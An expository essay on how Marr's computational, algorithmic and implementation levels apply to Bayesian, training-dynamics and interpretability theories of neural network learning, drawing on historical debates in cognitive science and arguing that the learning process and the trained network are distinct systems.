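# Marr's levels of analysis and theories of neural network learning

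## Marr's three levels and three ways to explain what a network learns

Marr's levels of analysis are a scheme for explaining any system that processes information, such as a brain, a pocket calculator or a computer program. David Marr (1945–1980), who devised the scheme, was a British neuroscientist who worked on vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He held that a full explanation has to answer three separate questions: what the system computes and why, what representations and procedure it uses, and how a physical device carries out that procedure. Psychologists and neuroscientists have long used the scheme to sort their theories, and some artificial neural network researchers have since adopted it.

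A neural network is a computer program with a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers automatically from examples, so nobody writes down how the finished program does its job. Theorists explain the outcome in several different ways. Some treat training as Bayesian inference, which means revising probabilities in light of data. Some trace how the numbers change during training. Others examine the trained network to find the parts that produce its behavior. According to the compatibility thesis, these theories need not be rivals, because they answer questions at different levels of Marr's scheme.

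### The three questions

Marr was reacting to the neuroscience of his day. Neuroscientists had become good at recording from single nerve cells but could say much less about what the circuits were for. In his posthumous book *Vision*, Marr (1982) compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying flight through feathers alone, because feathers make sense only to someone who already knows some aerodynamics.

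At the computational level, an investigator asks what the system computes, why that is the appropriate thing to compute, and by what logic anything could compute it. A theory at this level states and justifies a relation between inputs and outputs but, despite the name, contains no step-by-step procedure. At the algorithmic level, the investigator asks how the system represents its inputs and outputs and what procedure turns one into the other. At the implementation level, the investigator asks how the parts of a physical device, such as wires, nerve cells or wooden rods, realize those representations and that procedure.

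*Marr's Three Levels* (1991), a philosophical critique, lists other names for much the same division, including "semantic, syntactic and physical" and "content, form and medium". Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) distinguish Marr's "levels of analysis" from levels of organization, in which wholes are above their parts. A nerve cell is part of a brain, for example, but an algorithm is not part of the function it computes.

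Marr defined a representation as a formal system that makes certain information explicit, together with rules for how it does so. Thirty-seven, for example, is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. The notation determines which operations are easy. In Arabic numerals it is easy to tell whether a number is a power of ten but harder to tell whether it is a power of two, and in binary the reverse is true. Multiplying any two numbers is hard in Roman numerals.

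### The cash register

Marr (1982) explained the levels with a supermarket cash register. What the register computes is addition, a function that takes a pair of numbers to a single number, such as (3, 4) to 7. That is half of the computational-level explanation. The other half is why a register should add prices when it could, say, multiply them, and here Marr began from what shoppers would accept:

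- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing together with an item costs the same as the item alone.
- The order in which the goods reach the cashier does not change the total.
- Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately does not change the total.
- Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

Mathematicians know these as the rules for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses, and Marr took it as a theorem that they define addition. The four rules alone are not quite enough. A register that cubed every price, summed the cubes and took the cube root would satisfy all four, yet it would charge about $1.26 for two one-dollar items. A shopper who paid for the items separately would notice the difference only by adding the two payments, which takes addition for granted. For prices in whole cents, one more rule is enough to define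 addition: an extra one-cent item always raises the bill by one cent. With that rule included, Marr is right that an argument from a device's purpose can identify the function it ought to compute, without reference to numerals or machinery.

The algorithmic level begins with a choice of notation. A register that works in decimal can add 37 and 25 by the rule children learn at school. Starting from the right, it adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2 and carries 1. It then adds 3, 2 and the carried 1 to get 6, so the answer is 62. A register that works in binary adds 100101 and 011001 in the same way, carrying whenever a column exceeds 1, and gets 111110, or 62. The same notation also allows different procedures. A register could start at 37 and count up by one 25 times, which would be slow but give the same total. Marr noted that algorithms for the same job can differ in speed, in how well they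 tolerate small errors in the data, and in whether they do their steps one after another or all at once.

Marr's implementation level concerns the machine that runs the procedure. In a mechanical register, each digit can be a toothed wheel with ten positions, and a wheel that turns past nine pushes the next wheel forward by one. In an electronic register, the digits are electrical states of transistors. A child adding with a pencil may use the same carrying procedure as either machine. Marr's most extravagant example is a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set. It plays tic-tac-toe using a standard unbeatable strategy.

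### One function, many algorithms, many devices

Many algorithms can compute one function, and many devices can run one algorithm. Philosophers call this pattern multiple realization. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess AI systems for consciousness, makes it precise using coarse-graining, a term from statistical physics. Physicists coarse-grain a gas when they group together all the arrangements of molecules that share one temperature and pressure. Marr's levels result from doing this twice. The first step groups together all the complete physical descriptions of devices that execute the same algorithm, and each group is one item at the algorithmic level. The second step groups together all the algorithms that compute the same function, and each of these larger groups is one item at the computational level. A full description of a device therefore fixes its algorithm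 and its function, but knowing the function leaves the algorithm and the device open. This definition covers only the "what" of Marr's top level, because grouping algorithms by their inputs and outputs doesn't explain why that function suits the task.

*From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) gives another example of multiple realization: the Fourier transform, a mathematical operation that splits a signal into its frequencies. An engineer with fast digital adders and multipliers will compute it serially, using the fast Fourier transform, while one with a laser and photographic plates will compute it optically and in parallel. The theory of the transform is the same for both methods.

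A case from vision matters more here because evidence overturned an algorithm without changing the computational theory. Marr and his collaborator Tomaso Poggio had a theory of stereo vision, the recovery of depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes. In their theory, each point in one image matches at most one point in the other, and depth varies smoothly almost everywhere. They proposed one matching algorithm in 1976 and another in 1979. Experiments on human observers persuaded them that the brain uses something close to the 1979 algorithm, not the 1976 one. Marr remarked that the computational theory stayed the same.

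### Coupled "only loosely"

Marr described the three levels as coupled, "but only loosely". There is a wide choice at each level, and the questions at one level are fairly independent of those at the others. Some phenomena belong mainly to one level. For example, the afterimage people see after looking at a light bulb is explained mainly by the eye's physical mechanism. The Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that flips between two orientations as one looks at it, involves more than one level. A network of nerve cells with two stable states must have something to do with the flipping, but few people would accept an explanation that didn't mention that the drawing can be seen equally plausibly as either of two cubes.

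Marr's levels are only loosely coupled, but his own text gives little support for treating them as fully separate. He pointed out that a brain has roughly ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, while in the digital computers of his time the number of connections was comparable to the number of gates. Brains can therefore run highly parallel algorithms that suited those machines badly. Near the end of the book, an imaginary questioner asks whether the levels are really independent, and Marr answers "Not really". The computational theory is fairly free of the other two levels, since the task alone determines it, but the algorithm depends on both the theory and the hardware. He also granted that the best solution to a problem might be too hard for nerve cells to compute, so that the brain makes do with a "poor man's version". He suspected that people judge shape from shading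 this way.

The number of levels was not fixed either. Marr and Poggio (1976), in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, an MIT memo, listed four "nearly independent" levels: the nature of the computation, the algorithm, the particular mechanisms to which the algorithm is committed, and the hardware that realizes those mechanisms. Marr's working paper of the same year gives adders, multipliers and memories as examples of mechanisms, and transistors, diodes, neurons and synapses as examples of hardware. By 1982 mechanisms no longer had a separate level. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, recalled that the discussions had started from a different list, which he and Werner Reichardt had drawn up for the visual system of the fly: cells and circuits, algorithms, and behaviour. Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. Poggio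 thinks any complete list is somewhat arbitrary, and has since proposed a further level for learning. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), of DeepMind, applied the scheme to their own field in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*. They considered splitting the algorithmic level in two, as in the 1976 memo, but kept three levels.

### How a network learns

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights. The architecture is the fixed number of layers and units and the pattern of connections between them. Architecture and weights together determine the output for every possible input. Hidden activations are the numbers produced by the units between input and output,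 and they change with the input.

Training needs a score to improve. The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs fall short of the right answers on the training data. Gradient descent lowers it by repetition: compute how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, shift every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and do it again. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the rule as

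θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)),

where θ stands for all the weights, t counts the steps, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient (the list of its slopes, one for each weight) and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. This is far cheaper than a pass through the whole dataset, and it makes the path a little random. Initialization is the choice of starting weights, usually small random numbers.

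A network with a single weight w illustrates the rule. It outputs w times its input, and its only training example has input 2 and correct output 6. The squared-error loss is L = (2w − 6)². At w = 0 the loss is 36 and the gradient is −24, so a step with η = 0.1 moves w to 2.4 and reduces the loss to 1.44. The next step moves w to 2.88. Further steps bring w closer to 3, which fits the example exactly.

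Large networks often have more weights than the data can determine. If the toy network has a second weight, so that it outputs (w₁ + w₂) times its input, every pair of weights that sums to 3 fits the data perfectly. The final weights then depend on the initial weights. The two weights always have the same gradient, so gradient descent never changes the difference between them. With small enough steps, it goes from (0, 0) to (1.5, 1.5), and from (2, 0) to (2.5, 0.5).

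Bayesian inference handles the same surplus of solutions with probabilities. A prior assigns a probability to each hypothesis before any data arrive, and the posterior is the probability of each hypothesis afterwards. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood, which is the probability of the data if the hypothesis were true. In the toy network, each pair of weights is a hypothesis. Let the prior for each weight be an independent bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and assume the example contains no error. Only pairs that sum to 3 fit the example, and their relative probabilities depend only on the prior. The pair (1.5, 1.5) has the highest probability density, and the pair (2.5, 0.5) has about 0.37 times as much. Bayesian inference keeps the whole distribution over these pairs, whereas a run of gradient descent returns one of them.

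### Three explanations of one image classifier

Suppose a team trains a network to tell dogs from cats, using photographs in which the dogs all happen to stand on grass and the cats all sit indoors. The network labels new photographs of that kind almost perfectly, but it labels a cat on a lawn as a dog. A rule about the animal's shape would have fitted the training photographs just as well as a rule about grass. Why did the network learn the rule about grass?

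A Bayesian account explains what a network learns by how probable each rule is, given the photographs. The prior is often the distribution from which the initial weights are drawn. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and the function's prior probability is the total probability of those settings. Both rules fit every training photograph, so the likelihood is the same for both and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. If randomly drawn weights are a thousand times likelier to produce the grass rule than the shape rule, we should expect the trained network to use the grass rule. This explanation does not depend on how training changed the weights step by step.

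A dynamics account focuses on those steps. Researchers who take this approach ask where the weights started, which way the gradient pushed them and what the network learned first. They might say that, in the classifier, large patches of green affect the loss from the outset, so the weights that respond to them grow quickly. Soon those weights are enough to label the training photographs correctly, the loss falls close to zero, and the gradient shrinks before the weights that might have responded to ears and muzzles change much. Simon and colleagues call the emerging theory of such processes "learning mechanics" and model it on physics. They stress that experimenters can record every weight, gradient and activation at every step, and that the obstacle is the complexity of what they record. They also want the theory to cover the final weights and hidden representations that training produces.

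A representation account explains what inside the trained network turns the photograph of a cat on a lawn into the answer "dog". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for features, which are properties of the input that some pattern of hidden activations tracks (a grassy texture, say), and circuits, which are groups of units and connections that together carry out part of the computation. One standard test is activation patching, which Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, compare to causal interventions in neuroscience. The experimenter runs the network on the cat on the lawn, replaces the activations at one location with those that a cat on a sofa produced there, and checks whether the answer changes to "cat". If it does, that location carries information that the answer depends on. The result holds for this network regardless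 of how it got its weights. Simon and colleagues hope that mechanistic interpretability will be the biology of deep learning and learning mechanics its physics.

### The simple assignment

The simplest way to assign these accounts to Marr's levels is to give each its own level. It places the Bayesian account at the computational level, because that account uses a posterior to describe what an ideal learner should conclude from the data, and why, whatever procedure the learner uses. The dynamics account goes to the algorithmic level, because it follows the procedure of gradient descent step by step. The representation account goes to the implementation level, because researchers find features and circuits by examining the units and weights of a particular network, much as a physiologist examines nerve cells.

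Ku and colleagues made parts of this assignment earlier, when they sorted the methods for studying large language models by Marr's levels. They put Bayesian models of behaviour and explanations from the training objective at the computational level, and circuits and activation patching at the implementation level. One of their examples shows that a computational-level explanation can predict a network's behaviour without any knowledge of its weights. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, so one would expect it to do better when the right answer is a common string than when it is a rare one, even on tasks where frequency is irrelevant. McCoy and colleagues tested this in 2024 on then-current models. When GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more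 often in writing.

Ku and colleagues, however, use the algorithmic level to describe the representations and processes they can infer from a trained model's errors and similarity judgments, and they leave out the path of training. Hamrick and Mohamed did consider training when they analyzed the deep Q-network, a 2015 program that learned to play Atari video games. They placed its goal, maximizing reward, at the computational level. At the algorithmic level they placed Q-learning, a general procedure for estimating how much future reward each action will bring. They assigned the neural network's architecture and its optimizer, the rule that updates the weights, to the implementation level. Gradient descent is thus one level lower in their analysis than in the simple assignment. They expected readers to disagree with some of their placements and welcomed this, because people reveal unstated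 assumptions when they dispute where something belongs.

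## The argument that the theories need not conflict

The compatibility thesis rests on an argument with three premises:

1. The Bayesian account, the dynamics account and the representation account each answer a different one of Marr's questions.
2. All three accounts are about the same system.
3. The levels are loosely coupled, so a true answer at one level leaves several answers open at another.

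If the premises hold, the three accounts can all be true together.

Premise 1 is a level assignment, and researchers already disagree about such assignments, as Hamrick and Mohamed's placement of the optimizer shows. Premise 2 is open to doubt because the process that turns photographs into weights is not obviously the same system as the network that turns a photograph into a label. Premise 3 has the best support, which comes from Marr's own remarks on loose coupling and from examples in *Marr's Three Levels*. Classical genetics predicts how traits will be distributed among offspring without mentioning DNA, and a person can predict a computer's answer to an arithmetic problem without knowing anything about semiconductors. The higher-level explanation works because it would account for the behavior whatever the materials were, even if no one has built the same computer out of other materials.

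Even if all three premises are true, theories at different levels can still conflict. Loose coupling means that each computational answer fits several algorithms, not that it fits all of them. The claim that a cash register adds fits a register that carries digits and also one that counts up by ones. It does not fit a register that totals as many copies of the first number as the second number specifies, because that is a procedure for multiplying. The claims that a register adds and that it follows this procedure are at different levels, but they cannot both be true.

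The same can happen with the classifier that labels a cat on a lawn as a dog. Suppose a Bayesian theorist says that the network learned the rule about grass because randomly drawn weights favor that rule. An experimenter then patches activations and finds that the network's answer depends on the shape of the ears and not on the background. The simple assignment puts the two claims at different levels, but they can't both be true of this network. The three-premise argument therefore proves only that theories of these three kinds can agree. Finding out whether a particular Bayesian theory, a particular theory of training and a particular circuit diagram agree requires comparing them.

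Psychologists have argued over this kind of reconciliation since the 1980s, when the neural networks in question were models of the human mind.

### Broadbent and distributed memory

In 1985 James McClelland and David Rumelhart published a distributed model of memory, in which each memory is a pattern of activity across many units and no single unit stands for a word or a concept. The same units take part in many memories, and learning changes the strengths of the connections between them. The best-known alternative was John Morton's logogen model of 1969, a localist model in which every word has its own detector, called a logogen, that collects evidence for that word. Modelling the mind with networks of simple units became known as connectionism.

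The British psychologist Donald Broadbent replied in *A question of levels* (1985). He granted that memory is probably distributed but denied that this was a matter for psychology. According to Rumelhart and McClelland's *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent* (1985), he reasoned that whether a memory is distributed is a physiological question, which belongs to Marr's implementation level, while psychological theories belong to the computational level. On this view, psychological experiments cannot support the distributed model, and that model cannot challenge the logogen model.

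Broadbent supported this by claiming that a system with localized storage can compute anything a distributed system can. He also argued that localist theories could account for the experimental results. People recognize a word more easily if they have met it recently, but the benefit depends partly on whether they saw or heard it, and even on the format. Logogen theorists had responded by giving each word several logogens. Broadbent suggested that this was unnecessary, because an earlier encounter might leave effects all along the pathway that processes the word.

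Rumelhart and McClelland's main objection was that Broadbent had left out the algorithmic level and discussed only the computational and implementation levels. Their model belonged at the algorithmic level because it was a theory of how memory represents information and of the procedures that store and retrieve it. They thought most psychological theories, including the logogen model, belonged there too. Psychologists measure how long a task takes, which problems people find hard and how performance declines in noise, and none of these measurements bear on a theory that specifies only which function the mind computes.

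For the same reason, they found Broadbent's notion of equivalence too weak, using sorting as their example. Two programs that can both put any list in order are equivalent at the computational level, but they can differ enormously in how their running time grows with the length of the list. A program that compares every pair in a list of 1,000 names makes 499,500 comparisons. Merge sort, which sorts short lists and then merges them into longer ones, needs about 10,000, so the two programs can be told apart by timing them.

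Rumelhart and McClelland saw no reason why Broadbent's point about the pathway should count against their model. They had argued that almost any change to a word or its context that alters the pattern of activity will also alter the benefit of repetition. Their model had this property from the start, without extra logogens. They admitted that distributed and localist models would be hard to distinguish by experiment, especially if the localist model stored individual examples as well as a prototype for each category. But two models can make the same predictions from different assumptions about representation and process without one being an implementation of the other.

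They were right about the level on Marr's definitions. Marr put the choice of representation at the algorithmic level, and whether one unit or a thousand units stand for a word is a question about representation. Broadbent could place the two models on different levels only because his version of Marr's scheme had no level at which the models would compete.

Rumelhart and McClelland conceded that Broadbent was partly right, in a different sense of "level". Colleagues had told them that the logogen model was like a program in Pascal, a high-level language, and the distributed model was like the same program in assembly code, the detailed machine instructions that a compiler produces from Pascal. This raised the question of why psychologists would need the lower-level version. They replied that the two versions match exactly only when a compiler has produced one from the other, and most possible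 assembly programs were not compiled from Pascal. No compiler connects a psychologist's theory to a brain, so the brain may have no exact high-level description.

They preferred a comparison with physics. Newtonian mechanics makes the same predictions as quantum field theory over a wide range, often with much simpler calculations, but it fails in some situations. On this view, logogens are useful approximations to something that emerges from the interactions of many units. A logogen theorist has to decide whether a word has one logogen or three, whereas a distributed model can accommodate the functional equivalent of half a logogen.

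This comparison weakens the case for compatibility. In it, the two theories are at different levels, as Broadbent wanted, but they still conflict wherever their predictions differ, and in those cases the coarser theory is wrong.

### Smolensky on approximation

The physics comparison came from Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist then at the University of Colorado. Three years later, in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) criticized "blandly ecumenical" colleagues who welcomed neural networks as a fast, fault-tolerant way to run conventional AI programs. He thought they were avoiding a real disagreement.

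Smolensky distinguished two levels of description. At the conceptual level, theorists describe thought as the manipulation of symbols that stand for the concepts people consciously use. At the subconceptual level, they describe it as numerical activity in many units, each corresponding to something finer than a concept. He placed the subconceptual level between symbolic theories and neuroscience, so networks described at this level were not models of nerve cells. He thought that, for the time being, the level had clearer links to symbolic theories than to neuroscience.

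In a symbolic theory, behavior comes from hard rules, which either apply or do not, while in a network it comes from soft constraints, each of which favors an outcome with a certain strength. Suppose that a network forms the past tense of English verbs, and that every verb contributes 3 points in favor of adding "-ed", while a resemblance to "sing" and "ring" contributes up to 4 points in favor of changing the vowel. For most verbs the "-ed" ending wins, and the network appears to follow a rule. For an invented verb such as "spling", the vowel change might win. A psychologist who attributed the rule to the network would predict most of its outputs correctly and get the rest wrong, because the network contains only the competing constraints.

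If Smolensky is right, theorists at the two levels can cooperate, but only after someone has worked out where the higher-level approximation breaks down. Physicists have done this for Newtonian mechanics. If a Bayesian account of training holds only approximately, theorists would need to do the same for it, because it conflicts with an exact account of gradient descent wherever the approximation fails.

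### Does implementation matter to psychology?

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, two defenders of symbolic theories, took a position similar to Broadbent's. They held that connectionism was a theory of implementation and that implementation was irrelevant to psychological explanation. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, agreed that connectionism was a theory of implementation but denied that implementation was irrelevant.

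The claim that the cognitive level is independent of its implementation can mean two things. One is that a theorist can specify the cognitive level formally without mentioning what lies beneath it, as a programmer can understand a program in the logic language PROLOG without knowing the hardware. The other is that the implementation has no effect on higher-level processes. All parties agreed that this second claim was absurd, since hardware affects speed, reliability and what happens after damage. Chater and Oaksford argued that even if such a formal specification is possible, it does not make the implementation irrelevant.

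Their clearest example concerns speed. Connectionists had estimated that a mental process lasting less than a second can take at most about 100 steps in sequence. Most people can add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 in under a second, so that limit rules out the cash register's method of counting up in ones, which would take a million steps. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that neural firings might not be the right thing to count. Chater and Oaksford replied that a limit ten or a hundred times higher would still rule out many algorithms, and the million-step addition is among them.

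Fodor and Pylyshyn also suggested that a symbolic system could tolerate damage if it spread the contents of each memory register over a wide physical area. Chater and Oaksford answered that spreading information out is not enough. In a distributed network, similar things have similar patterns of activity, so damage may produce a sensible error, such as turning the pattern for another fruit into the pattern for "apricot". An arbitrary code does not relate patterns to meaning in this way, so damage to it would not produce errors of this kind.

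Chater and Oaksford in effect accepted that a symbolic theory and a network theory may both be true of one mind, but they argued that facts about the network can rule out many symbolic theories that would otherwise be acceptable. They doubted that any symbolic theory would remain acceptable without help from the implementation, though they presented this as a hunch that only attempts to build such systems could settle.

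### Networks and Bayesian models

By 2008 the main alternative to connectionism in this debate was a family of Bayesian models called structured probabilistic models, which makes the dispute more like current arguments about machine learning. In these models, a learner considers possible structures for a domain, such as a family tree of species or a grammar, and uses Bayes' rule to judge which best explains the data. Rogers and McClelland had proposed instead that people's knowledge of everyday things lies in connection weights that change gradually with experience.

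Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum, who worked on the Bayesian side, wrote in *Structured models of semantic cognition* (2008) that the two approaches operate at different levels of analysis and "may ultimately be compatible". Rogers and McClelland disagreed. In *A simple model from a powerful framework that spans levels of analysis* (2008), they replied that the approaches differed at all of Marr's levels, including in what they took the mind to be trying to compute.

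Both sides set out their positions at greater length in 2010, in companion articles in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic models of cognition*, recommended starting with the problem that the mind has to solve and working down to mechanisms. They denied that a Bayesian theory implies anything Bayesian-looking in the machinery, and their example was a multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network with several layers of units. Each setting of its weights is a hypothesis about how inputs relate to outputs. If the training error is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, Bayes' rule becomes

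−log p(w | D) = E(w) − log p(w) + constant,

where w is the list of weights, D the data, E(w) the training error and p(w) the prior. Whatever minimizes the right-hand side maximizes the posterior. Backpropagation is the standard method for computing the gradient in a layered network, and with it gradient descent can move downhill on this quantity until it reaches at least a local peak of the posterior. At no point does the network list its hypotheses or apply Bayes' rule.

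This is the closest forerunner of the compatibility thesis, with Bayesian inference as the computation and gradient descent as the algorithm. Whether the two agree depends on the prior, the starting weights and the loss. Consider a toy network whose output is (w₁ + w₂) times its input. Under a uniform prior, every pair of weights that fits the data has the same posterior density, so the posterior doesn't determine which pair training will return. Under a prior that gives smaller weights higher density, the posterior peaks where the two weights are equal, but gradient descent on the error alone reaches that peak only if they start out equal. To make it climb this posterior from any starting point, the programmer has to add −log p(w) to the loss, which penalizes large weights.

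In *Letting structure emerge*, McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010) denied that the two approaches were "simply different levels of description". They argued that the approaches already differ at the computational level. If children do not set out to select the correct grammar, a theory of the best way to select one addresses the wrong problem.

The two groups also disagreed about what people know. Griffiths and colleagues described experiments in which participants learned that, for example, horses, cows and dolphins share some property and then judged whether all mammals have it. A Bayesian model that arranged the animals in a tree matched these judgments better than one that placed them in a two-dimensional space. The spatial model did better when participants judged whether an artifact found near certain American cities would also be found near all the major ones. Griffiths and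 colleagues concluded that people use different structures for different domains. McClelland and colleagues objected that real domains do not fit such structures. For example, predatory birds, fish and mammals share properties that cut across the branches of any tree of species. A network's weights, by contrast, can approximate a blend of several structures. These claims about what a learner acquires cannot both be true, even if the theories are assigned to different levels of analysis.

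McClelland and colleagues' most detailed example comes from infancy. A baby of 8 to 10 months watches an experimenter hide a toy repeatedly at place A and finds it there each time. The experimenter then hides it at B, and after a short delay the baby reaches for A. The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget took this as a sign that the baby does not yet believe that objects exist independently of its own actions. A rival model attributes the error to how the nervous system plans a reach, with a memory of earlier reaches to A building up during the delay and overcoming the fading trace of the event at B. This model correctly predicted two results that are hard to explain by what the baby believes about objects: babies sometimes make the error when there is no hidden toy, and a change in the baby's posture between the A and B trials can abolish it.

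The example is better evidence against Piaget than against Bayesian models, since McClelland and colleagues acknowledged that Bayesian researchers had not focused on the task. Still, it shows how experiments on a mechanism can count against an explanation in terms of hypotheses and beliefs.

Griffiths and colleagues replied that they used the optimal solution as a guide to what a mechanism is for. They did not regard people as optimal, but expected them to approximate that solution in various ways. They also thought that committing to the wrong mechanism was a greater danger, because most connectionist networks are far simpler than real neural tissue.

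McClelland and colleagues described an experiment in which people who had plenty of time to make predictions drew correct causal inferences, while people who had to respond quickly to the same contingencies seemed to learn by something like simple adjustment of connection weights. The optimal solution was the same in both conditions. Griffiths and colleagues saw no inconsistency, since different task demands may call on different mechanisms. That is a fair answer if their theory describes only the ideal solution. But then the theory does not explain why the two groups behaved differently, and critics may reasonably ask what evidence could count against it.

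### Agreeing on the assignment

Some of the disagreement arose because the term "computational level" had changed its meaning. Love (2015) observed that, as Bayesian explanations became popular, researchers repurposed the term to mean the optimal relation between inputs and outputs under some set of assumptions. A psychologist who uses it to mean whatever function people actually compute can therefore disagree with a Bayesian colleague even though both place their theories at the computational level.

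A theory's mathematical form does not determine its level of analysis. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) noted in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that Bayes' rule can specify the best solution to a problem, which is a computational-level use, or describe the steps people go through when they weigh hypotheses, which is an algorithmic-level use. The same is true of formal logic.

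Their paper offered a new way to settle the old dispute between symbolic and neural network accounts of the mind. Neural networks now show abilities that psychologists once took as evidence that the mind uses symbols. For example, about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a syntactic structure that matched no sentence in its training data. The paper therefore proposed that symbolic systems describe the problems that minds and networks solve, at the computational level, while networks give an increasingly complete account of how both approximate the solutions, at the algorithmic level.

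This settlement requires symbolic theorists to give something up. Many had claimed that people's mental processes operate on symbols, and the 2025 paper argues that the traditional evidence no longer supports that claim. A symbolic theory that moves up to the computational level avoids conflict with the network theory because it makes fewer claims. If a rule that adds "-ed" is treated as a description of the function rather than as an algorithm, it has implications only for which past tense people should produce, and no longer for their reaction times or the errors they make under pressure. The paper does leave room for a symbolic theory to return to the algorithmic level if interpretability research finds that networks carry out symbolic procedures internally.

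Theorists of neural network training can make the same kind of move, so anyone who assigns a theory to a level also has to say what the theory is supposed to explain. Suppose the team with the dog and cat photographs retrains its classifier with a larger learning rate, and the network learns the rule about shape. The distribution of starting weights, the architecture and the photographs haven't changed, so neither has the Bayesian posterior. If the Bayesian theorist claimed only to describe what an ideal learner would conclude, the result doesn't contradict that claim. If the theorist claimed that the posterior explains why the network learned the rule about grass in the first run, that explanation competes directly with the dynamics account, and the second run is evidence against the Bayesian explanation.

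## The learning process and the trained network are different systems

The second premise of the argument for compatibility is that the Bayesian, dynamics and representation accounts are about the same system. Simon and colleagues make a similar claim about mechanistic interpretability and their own subject, the mathematics of training. They write that the two fields "study the same system" at different levels of abstraction, and so can and should work together. The system they mean is deep learning. But deep learning is a technique, and using it involves two systems, a program that produces a network and the network it produces.

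### What goes in and what comes out

The learning process takes a dataset D and returns weights θ. The trained network keeps those weights fixed, takes an input x and returns an output f(x; θ). In the toy network with a single weight, the learning process takes the pair (2, 6) and returns a weight very close to 3. The trained network then takes a new input, such as 5, and returns about 15 after one multiplication.

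The coarse-graining definition in *From cacophony to hierarchy* offers a test of whether two descriptions belong to one stack of levels. It requires two devices in the same physical state to share an algorithm and a function. Suppose two computers each hold a network with the weight 3. Gradient descent found the weight on one, and a student divided 6 by 2 and typed the answer into the other. The two networks are alike in every physical detail that matters to their operation, but different procedures produced them. The training algorithm is therefore not a higher-level description of the trained network. It is not a lower-level description either, because whatever implements an algorithm must be active while the algorithm runs, and a classifier can go on labelling photographs for years after gradient descent stops.

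Many training runs could return the same weights, so a many-to-one map connects the learning process to the trained network. This map goes from a process to its product, whereas Marr's levels are different descriptions of the same system. A coarser description of a training run, such as a graph of the loss over time, still describes training rather than the trained network.

People can also understand the learning process much better than the trained network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out that a programmer can define a network that learns to recognize objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, and that students learn how such code works. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody they knew could say how it told a cat from a dog. They explained that most of the information in the weights comes from the world, which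 is hard to summarize. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without losing, but no short list of rules is known for Go. Someone who recognizes balloons knows that they can be rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no compact principle generates such facts.

Understanding the training code isn't enough to work out what the trained network computes. Someone who understands a classifier's training code but has never seen the training photographs can't say whether the network will respond to grass or to ears, whereas someone who understands a cash register's algorithm can work out what the register computes. This is stronger evidence that there are two systems than our uneven understanding of them. Uneven understanding doesn't prove it, because a programmer can understand a program without understanding the chip that runs it, and interpretability researchers have learned a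 good deal about trained networks since 2019.

*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review, describes a proposal to accept this difficulty. The proposal's supporters describe a network by its architecture, the quantity that training optimizes and the learning algorithm, and treat its particular computations as whatever emerges from those. This describes the learning process compactly, except for the dataset, which the review concedes is not compact. The description gives an engineer most of what they need to train another such network, but it doesn't explain why a particular trained network classified a cat on a lawn as a dog.

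### One classifier, two sets of levels

Each system has its own goal, algorithm and implementation. The table below lists them for the dog and cat classifier. We assume for convenience that the classifier is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image.

| Level | Learning process | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | From labelled photographs, find weights that give the right labels, on new photographs as well as old ones | From one photograph, give a label. The team wanted "dog" for dogs; the network gives "dog" for grass |
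| Algorithmic | Represent each photograph as pixel values and each candidate solution as a list of weights; start from small random weights and run stochastic gradient descent | Represent grassy texture in hidden activations; combine the evidence from all parts of the image and pick the label with the higher score |
| Implementation | A rack of processors that stores the photographs, weights and gradients and does the arithmetic | The chip in a phone that stores the finished weights and does the arithmetic |

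The top row shows why it matters which system a theorist means. The learning process found weights that fit every photograph it received, so if the network fails on new ones, the training photographs may be at fault. But the trained network is bad at telling dogs from cats, and it mislabels a cat on a lawn. The statement "the system solved its problem" is therefore true only if "the system" means the learning process.

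The middle row can also include neural collapse, a regularity that Papyan and colleagues reported in 2020 and that Simon and colleagues describe. By the end of training, the activations in a classifier's last hidden layer tend to form one tight cluster for each class. This classifier would have a dog cluster and a cat cluster, and the photograph of the cat on the lawn would land in or near the dog cluster. Neural collapse is a fact about how the trained network represents its inputs, regardless of the procedure that produced the clusters.

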